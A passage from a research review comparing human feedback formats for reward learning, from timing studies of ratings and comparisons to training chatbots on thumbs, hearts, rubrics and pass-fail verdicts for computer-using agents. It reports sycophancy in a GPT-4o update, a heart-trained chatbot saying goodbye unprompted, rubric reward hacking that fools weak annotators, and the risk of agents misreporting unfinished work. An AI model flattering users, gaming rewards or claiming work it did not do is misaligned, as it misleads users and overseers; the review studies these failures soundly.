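| Counting spelling mistakes | 8 | 46% | 40% | 525 s | 144 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 10 | 17% | 13% | 70 s | 31 s |
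| Estimating distances between cities | 16 | 46% | 17% | 305 s | 84 s |
| Estimating the pitch of piano notes | 10 | 31% | 20% | 134 s | 66 s |
| Rating image search results | 20 | 27% | 22% | 185 s | 105 s |

For taglines and search results, which have no right answers, "errors" means how often workers disagreed with one another. Comparing was more accurate and took less total time in every task. The largest gap in accuracy was for distances. Workers' numerical estimates put two distances in the wrong order 46% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while workers who compared the distances directly were wrong 17% of the time.

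The times are for whole tasks, which makes each comparison look faster than it was. If each photograph appeared in only one pair, someone comparing ten photographs gave five answers, while someone scoring them gave ten. On that assumption, each comparison of ages took 6.2 seconds and each score took 7.0. By the same calculation, a single comparison was much faster than a single score for spelling and distances, about as fast for piano notes, and slower for taglines, circles and search results.

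Much of the conflict with White and colleagues therefore comes from whether time is measured per item judged or per answer. Comparisons were faster per item in both studies. Ratings were faster per answer for robot clips, while the per-answer results for crowd workers are mixed.

The tasks also differed in ways that would favour ratings for robot clips. People can take in a photograph or a circle at a glance, but they have to watch a clip. If White and colleagues' participants watched the two clips one after the other, the second clip would explain roughly 40% to 75% of the extra 2.6 seconds per comparison. The rating scales also differed, and choosing between "good" and "bad" is much easier than putting a number on the pitch of a note. Finally, comparisons slow down when the items are alike, and White and colleagues attribute the slow comparisons of the running robot to very similar clips.

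Recent studies of pictures also give mixed results. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), rating a painting took 27.3 seconds on average and comparing two took 10.7. But the researchers needed ten comparisons per painting to match the performance from five ratings, which reduced the time saved from about 60% to 21%. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference between the time eight people took to rate captions and the time they took to compare them. A rating took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading. The researchers suggest that comparing saves more time when the judgement needs more thought.

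In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 art experts rated paintings and also compared them in pairs. Their median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per rating and from 21 to 28 seconds per comparison, so which format was faster depended on the person. In total, they spent about 7 hours rating and 108 hours comparing. Since the times per answer were similar, the difference must come from the number of pairs they judged.

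The interface can affect annotators' speed as much as the feedback format does. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had ten experts spend 21 minutes comparing clips two at a time and 21 minutes using a tool for comparing groups of clips. With the group tool, they produced 86.7% more comparisons, and their error rate fell from 12.8% to 10.8%. The group tool led to better policies in seven of the ten sessions. White and colleagues' participants gave 61% more ratings than comparisons, which is a smaller difference, so a better interface for comparisons could plausibly reverse that result.

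Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few answers in each format on items whose true values are known, and using comparisons if the errors in them are small enough. This takes little effort and is safer than relying on a study of different material.

### Asking how much better, or why

An annotator watches two clips for several seconds to make a comparison that yields one bit, so researchers may want to ask for more information while the annotator still remembers both clips.

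*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways for people to compare a pair of clips, a slider and an ordinary choice with an "about equal" option. The slider had 21 positions, ranging from a strong preference for one clip to a strong preference for the other. The clips showed a robot arm serving a drink, and they differed in the drink, the speed, the height of the path and whether the arm passed over a pan. Eighteen people took part in one experiment and 14 in another, with ten questions per method.

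The reward learned from the slider predicted people's answers to ten further slider questions significantly better than the reward learned from ordinary comparisons. But participants did not rate the robot's best movement under the slider reward significantly higher than its best movement under the comparison reward. They also found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive. The researchers measured ease of use with a survey, not by timing participants.

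The benefit may be modest partly because people place a slider imprecisely. Based on pilot trials, the researchers set the standard deviation of the error at 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. A slider with 21 positions could convey up to 4.4 bits per answer, but with errors that large it conveys less than 1 bit if true preferences are spread evenly along the scale. The same errors also reduce the information in an ordinary comparison, so the slider can still be better, but by much less than its number of positions suggests.

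In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, ten people taught a simulated car how to drive. Each answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 with a follow-up question about which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, mattered most to their choice. They could skip the follow-up if they were unsure. They then saw both learned driving styles in ten test situations and preferred the one learned with follow-up questions 74% of the time.

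The follow-up question may have improved the comparisons. In a pilot study, the rationality coefficient for the choices was 5.65 with the question and 1.6 without it. For two drives whose rewards differ by 1, these values imply that people pick the better one 99.6% of the time with the question and 83% without it. Participants in the main study agreed that the question helped them compare. But when the algorithm was going to ask for a reason, it favoured pairs of drives that differed in only a few features, and those may be easier to judge.

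This test gave both methods the same number of queries but did not time them. If the follow-up question doubled the time per query, the fair baseline would have been 40 ordinary comparisons. The 74% shows that reasons carry useful information, but not whether they are worth the time.

Peng and colleagues recorded how long their annotators took. They hired 36 people online and divided them into three groups of 12. All of them judged 30 pairs of mushrooms using scoring rules the researchers gave them. One group only compared the mushrooms. Another also said which mushroom was better on each feature, and the third did all of this and described in words which features mattered. The extra questions improved the learned reward, so it matters how much time they added.

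The group that judged every feature took significantly longer than the group that only compared ($p = 0.03$). The group that also gave descriptions did not take significantly longer than the comparison-only group ($p = 0.41$), and the researchers conclude that such questions do not significantly increase effort. But this group answered all the same questions as the first group, plus one more. The extra question probably did not save time, so it is more likely that some people simply work faster than others.

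Twelve people per group is too few to average out such differences. Suppose the task takes ten minutes on average and individual times have a standard deviation of four minutes. The group averages would then have to differ by nearly three minutes for the difference to be statistically significant. If descriptions added two minutes, or 20%, an experiment of this size would detect the increase only about one time in three. Descriptions could therefore take substantially longer even if the experiment found no significant difference. Having the same people use both formats would be a much more sensitive test, because each person's speed would affect both times.

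Explaining a judgement in full can take much longer than making it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people judging the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot conversations, with 100 items each per topic. A judgement took just under a minute on average. Explaining it aloud afterwards took another 275 seconds for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness, so a judgement with reasons took about six times as long as one without. Naming a feature of a mushroom is much quicker than explaining an opinion about a conversation.

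In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people compared images of public spaces, using a slider for each criterion. Showing all six criteria at once increased fatigue, so the researchers cut the number to three per pair of images, which improved engagement. Methods that ask annotators to judge every segment on every category could cause similar fatigue.

### Feedback in words

In Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, words replace the comparison altogether.

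 The annotator watches one clip of a robot arm and types how it should change, such as "move farther from the stove". Two networks turn clips and sentences into lists of numbers, so that adding the list for a sentence, $\psi$, to the list for a clip, $\phi$, gives the list for an imaginary clip with that change. The reward model then treats the remark as a comparison that the imaginary clip won:

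$$P(\text{improved} \succ \text{seen}) = \frac{e^{r(\phi + \psi)}}{e^{r(\phi + \psi)} + e^{r(\phi)}}$$

The method also assumes that people mention the change that would help most. It therefore compares the imaginary clip with those that other remarks would have produced, and counts the clip based on the annotator's remark as better each time, so one sentence can supply many comparisons.

Ten people gave both language feedback and comparisons to a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They answered 20 queries in each format and rated the robot's best movement after every five. Language led to significantly higher ratings over the whole session. It also took 11.3% less time per query, including typing, because people watched one clip instead of two. Per clip, language took about 1.8 times as long as comparisons. Times varied more with language than with comparisons,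 depending on the clip. Nine people were satisfied with the time language took and one with the time comparisons took, but eight found comparisons convenient and six found language convenient.

In this small test, language was better both per answer and per minute, but the calculation does not include the preparation. To link words to movements, the researchers first collected 321 trajectories of the arm and paired them with 496 sentences about its speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. The system cannot interpret remarks about objects missing from that data.

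Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, tested ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, for whom answering is physically hard. Participants watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them, using three methods in varying order. A questionnaire with fixed levels took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and free comments in speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The comparison method required 153 answers, but participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. That is about 44 seconds per comparison, more than six times as long as in White and colleagues' study.

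Comments were rated as less demanding than comparisons on every measure of workload. They were also rated as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, despite taking two minutes longer, so time alone can be a poor measure of burden. But the comparison method was unusually demanding because it set out to cover every pair of settings. An algorithm that selected which pairs to compare would have needed fewer comparisons, although Shankar and colleagues argue that even these would be too many for these users. A language model turned the comments into decision trees for the robot, so the study does not show how well such comments would train a reward model.

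### Giving the same answer twice

Fast answers are of little use if people would later change them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better, a rate that random choices could easily produce.

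If people have a fixed preference and each answer matches it with probability $p$, independently of the other, two answers agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement of 68% corresponds to $p = 0.8$, or one wrong answer in five. Christiano and colleagues assumed that about one answer in twenty would be wrong even for obvious pairs. Preferences between chatbot responses are probably less stable than judgements of which robot ran further, so the figure may not apply to them. The difference between strong and slight preferences is a reason to record preference strength, even if only to give doubtful answers less weight.

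Another problem with ratings is that an annotator who expects more of the robot as it improves may give the same walk a lower rating later in training. In a comparison, the annotator judges both clips by the same standard, so the shift cancels out. White and colleagues acknowledge that attention and fatigue may make ratings inconsistent, but leave measuring this to future work.

Fatigue may also affect comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes ways to check whether changes in a rater's state systematically distort comparisons, but treats this as a possibility to test. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, knew of no study that had tried to measure annotator fatigue in reinforcement learning. They describe evidence from surveys that tired people answer differently, sometimes by choosing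 the same option repeatedly. Practice has the opposite effect, as annotators get to know the task. The effect of fatigue may also depend on the feedback format. They cite an experiment in which people who told an agent what to do gave more and better feedback, and for longer, than people who evaluated its actions.

The clearest recent evidence of fatigue comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), in which three people labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. The average run of identical consecutive labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more became common mainly for two of the annotators, in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply.

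Long runs alone would not prove fatigue. If labels come in random order and label $i$ has frequency $p_i$, the average run length is

$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}$$

For three equally common labels, the expected run length is 1.5. It rises to 1.8 if the shares become 60%, 20% and 20%, even if no annotator is tired. Agreement on the sentiment labels fell at the same time, which makes fatigue a more plausible explanation there. But anyone looking for long runs in robot ratings would have to allow for the agent's progress, because a better agent earns more "good" ratings in a row.

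Researchers can help annotators score consistently. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the screen shows four earlier clips with their scores next to each new one, and the annotator can revise the old scores. A few users used about 300 scores to train a robot arm to press a button. Kharyal and colleagues let participants extend the scale downwards if a clip was worse than any they had already given the lowest grade. Neither study measured how much its method improved consistency. Looking at reference clips takes time, which could reduce the advantage of rating one clip at a time.

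Asking annotators the same question twice would show how much their ratings drift. The art experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* re-rated 10 paintings and re-judged 30 pairs, with other items in between. They did all the ratings before the comparisons, so that the comparisons could not influence their scores. The same design would work for robot clips.

### The timings side by side

Times in the table are averages unless otherwise noted. The times for Shah and colleagues assume that each item appeared in one pair. A dash means there is no error rate to compare.

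| Study | Material | People | Time per answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | Robot clips | 20 | Rating 4.3 s, comparison 6.9 s | – |
| Shah and colleagues | Ages in photographs | 100, split between formats | Score 7.0 s, comparison 6.2 s (medians) | Scores 17%, comparisons 13% |
| Shah and colleagues | Distances between cities | 100, split between formats | Score 19 s, comparison 10.5 s (medians) | Scores 46%, comparisons 17% |
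| *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* | Paintings | 7 per format | Rating 27.3 s, comparison 10.7 s | – |
| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | Image captions | 8 | Rating about 10 s, comparison not significantly faster | – |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Paintings | 15 experts | Rating 12–46 s, comparison 21–28 s (medians) | – |
| *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Agent behaviour | 10 experts | 86.7% more comparisons in the same time with groups | Groups 10.8%, pairs 12.8% |
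| Yang and colleagues | Robot arm clips | 10 | Typed remark 11.3% faster than a comparison | – |
| Shankar and colleagues | Robot videos | 10 | Comparison 44 s; all comments together 376 s | – |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | Chatbot conversations | 21 | Judgement 56–57 s, spoken reasons 275–309 s more | – |

None of these studies timed category labels for a large set of skills. The nearest evidence comes from Hussonnois and colleagues, who tested themselves and took about three seconds per label, but with only four easy categories. How long people take with longer lists and how often they confuse similar categories are unknown.

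The timing data for the other formats is also incomplete. White and colleagues timed only two rating classes against comparisons, although their expert did better with three to seven classes. These studies report no times for the slider or the question about the most important feature, and Peng and colleagues give test results for time but not the times themselves. Yang and colleagues timed remarks about how one clip should change, a narrower task than describing everything good and bad about a behaviour.

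## Evidence from language models in public use

The robot studies had at most about a hundred annotators. A chatbot's developer can collect judgements from millions of users and can also pay thousands of people to grade responses. In this setting, the language model is the policy, the conversation so far is the state, and a response takes the place of a segment.

Language models in public use can show which users choose to give feedback and what happens to a feedback signal once a developer optimises for it. They provide weaker evidence about the effect of the feedback format itself, because a company that adds users' reactions to its training usually changes the annotators, the question asked and other parts of the training at the same time.

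### Single labels without pairs

A comparison needs two responses to the same prompt, but a chatbot normally shows only one. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on that response is a two-class rating. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which trains a language model on such ratings without a separate reward model. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

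The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the reference model's probability. The implied reward is

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is positive if training has made the response more probable. The loss for one labelled response is

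$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases} \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The loss on a good response falls as its implied reward rises above the reference point $z_0$, and the loss on a bad response falls as its implied reward drops below $z_0$. The reference point is the average implied reward of the model's own responses, which the algorithm estimates roughly by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights of good and bad labels.

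Suppose $r$ is 12, $z_0$ is 2, $\beta$ is 0.1 and both weights are 1. Since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, the loss is 0.27 if the user liked the response and 0.73 if the user disliked it. In a response of 200 word pieces, an implied reward of 12 means that each piece has become only about 6% more probable on average.

The term $\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ has the same form as Jeon and colleagues' probability that a person presses +1, with $z_0$ in place of the reward the person expected. The usual approach is to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability, which gives the most influence to labels that contradict the model. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation instead gives little influence to labels that strongly contradict the model. If a user likes a response whose implied reward is 50 below the reference point, the label's influence on that reward is only about 3% of the maximum. An accidental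 thumbs-up therefore does little damage, but the model may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. The trade was worthwhile in their tests, where switching to the negative logarithm lowered one model's score on school mathematics problems from 53.5% to 42.5%.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* compares a method that trains a language model on single good-or-bad labels with direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons. Neither method uses a separate reward model. To get single labels, the researchers split each comparison, labelling the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. Single labels matched or beat comparisons on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers kept only one response per prompt, so that no pairs remained. The resulting model beat a set of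 reference responses 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the model trained on comparisons. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so this is better evidence that single labels were no worse than that they were better.

Real users may click one thumb much more often than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the good labels together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With one good label for every ten bad ones, each good label gets 10 to 15 times the weight of each bad one. A model trained this way outperformed one trained with direct preference optimisation even after the researchers had discarded 90% of the good examples. But they discarded these at random, and users who click only when a response delights or annoys them do not produce a random sample.

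### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update it discusses added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

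Thumbs data probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weight of the new signal or a test of the same update without it. The episode is also weak evidence about ratings as a format, because the same users might have picked the more flattering response if OpenAI had asked them to choose between two.

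Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses and how much they used it. The results looked good, but this check was not independent of the training, because thumbs ratings are unlikely to reveal a fault that they reward. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went by the users' reactions.

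In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure because a user can click thumbs up or down as soon as a response appears, days before finding out whether the advice was good.

### Training on heart reactions

Meta ran the controlled test missing from OpenAI's account. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart, or "Love", reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would come back. When the share of responses with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same difference in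 thumbs-up.

Only about one response in a thousand received a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict whether a response would get one. This works like the success classifiers used for robots, except that the negative examples are mostly responses users didn't react to, including ones they found useful.

For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried each version. The researchers then trained three versions of a language model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

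| Weight of predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller increase is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the true interval is probably wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many.

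The reward mistakenly favored goodbyes because users often give a heart as they close a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart. Both the goodbye and the heart happened because the conversation was ending, but the policy could produce only the goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in turn after turn to users who had not asked to leave. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

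The results also depended on who gave feedback. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The classifier also gave justified refusals low scores, because users rarely send hearts after a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell somewhat.

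Because users were assigned at random and only one weight changed, the experiment is strong evidence about what optimising for hearts does. It did not include a model trained on comparisons from the same users, so it cannot separate the effect of the feedback format from the effect of who chose to react.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Paid annotators can judge every response they are given, so researchers can compare feedback formats directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators saw a prompt and two responses. They first rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs.

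The researchers, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, trained reward models from the same language model on each kind of data. For ratings they used regression on the helpfulness score. For comparisons they used the Bradley–Terry loss, either in its ordinary form or multiplied by the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$L = -m \log \sigma\big(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$$

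One "much better" then counts as much as three "slightly better" answers. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ordered correctly, averaged over four kinds of task.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
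| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into comparisons | 92.9 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on comparisons were effectively tied. The 0.3-point difference between them amounts to about nine pairs, and the researchers had used RewardBench scores to choose which versions to report. Recording how strong each preference was made a larger difference, 1.2 points, than the choice between ratings and comparisons.

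Using both formats helped a little, probably because they contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Converting ratings into comparisons cannot recover those preferences, which may be why the last row shows no gain. The same conversion did more harm when the researchers trained a chatbot directly on the pairs. That chatbot had a 47.7% win rate in one automated test, against 52.8% for a chatbot trained on real comparisons.

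This is the cleanest evidence on format from language models, but the same people rated both responses just before comparing them, so their comparisons were not independent of their ratings. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. The study also doesn't report how long each format took. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a successor from the same company, dismisses RewardBench as a test of the best reward models because top scores exceed 95% and some pairs contain accidental clues to the right answer.

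Annotators for the 2024 dataset also explained each preference in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write such an explanation before naming the better response, and it scored 88.1. A model trained to name only the better response scored 90.0, so free-form explanations did not help with fewer than 7,000 training examples.

The successor dataset has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, and a companion dataset contains written feedback on the same responses. In *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the NVIDIA group used this feedback more productively by having a language model extract yes-or-no statements from each comment, such as "includes inline comments: no", and cite the passage that supported each one. The researchers kept a statement only if the other annotators of that response had written something similar, which reduced 1.2 million statements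 to about 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority verdict agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

A reward model trained on these statements learns to predict whether a response satisfies a named criterion. It could outperform a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. The researchers also make a good argument against thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings given without a reason. The most popular comment is the funniest on some forums and the most accurate on others, so a bare "good" doesn't show which quality the person had in mind.

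### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can also write the criteria first. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for the response to one prompt, each with a weight, and a model annotator decides whether the response meets each of them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

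where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the model annotator finds that it holds and 0 otherwise. Negative weights mark things the response should avoid.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild burn. The rubric gives 5 points for recommending cooling it under running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 for recommending ice. A response that mentions only the water gets $(5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7$. Adding a sentence about when to see a doctor raises the reward to 1, even if the longer response makes a false claim that no criterion covers.

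People influence this reward by writing criteria, so they don't have to judge every response. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, but language models generate much larger collections of rubrics for training.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for two ways a policy could exploit a rubric, the first of which is to fool the model annotator. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini as a weak annotator or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. Three leading models of early 2026 then checked the criteria that the policy had started to satisfy since the previous check.

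With the weak annotator, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. A typical error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response covered only one part. With the stronger annotator, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak annotator peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger annotator was still improving when training ended.

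The weak annotator's reward kept rising after quality had peaked, so it could not be used to detect the peak. The researchers instead had the policy write responses with the rubric provided, then measured the probability the policy assigned to the same responses without the rubric. This measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in quality as judged by the panel.

The second way is for the model to actually meet the rubric's criteria while getting worse on qualities the rubric omits. After medical training with the stronger annotator, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

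The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something. Listing the facts a response should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this explanation rests on correlations, and they trained only one model per setting. The final judges were also models, though they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

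Several groups are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the model annotator to observe when a policy begins to exploit them.

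### Pass or fail for computer-using agents

Language models now operate computers, and judging this work takes much longer than judging a clip. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers for up to 100 steps. Three annotators independently reviewed every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning in a trajectory, then marked it as a success or a failure. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined it together. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had not found or checked it on the computer.

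The 1,019 labels took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per trajectory, including the reviews and a second check of difficult cases. In White and colleagues' study, people took 4.3 seconds to rate a robot clip as good or bad. Both tasks had the same number of classes, so nearly all of the difference in time comes from the material being labelled and how carefully it was labelled.

Sun and colleagues used the labels to test 27 model annotators. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human verdict 89.7% of the time. On 284 hard cases, most of which had divided the human annotators, it agreed 69.7% of the time, about the same as if it had called every trajectory a failure. Across all the models, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one. Accepting failures is the more harmful error for training, as it is with success classifiers.

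The models relied more on the agent's description of its work than on the screenshots. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the models received changed accuracy by less than half a point. Vision-language models that judge robot videos can also mistake failures for successes when the two look alike, but a computer-using agent can also state that it has finished.

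People label too slowly to supply the reward directly. A modest training run needs about 51,200 verdicts, which would take people 40,000 hours. Using Claude Opus 4.8 instead would cost about $4,000. The researchers therefore trained a small reward model on nearly 100,000 examples labelled by other models, keeping only trajectories on which almost all the strong model annotators agreed. Using this reward model for the same run would cost about $68. On the hard cases, it caught 57.6% of the failures, compared with 14.1% before this training, but the share of real successes it accepted fell from 97.7% to 66.3%.

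Agreement between models is a weaker safeguard than agreement between people, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. The tests also used finished trajectories from agents that had never trained against this reward model, so they don't measure how quickly an agent would learn to write a convincing report of work it hadn't done.
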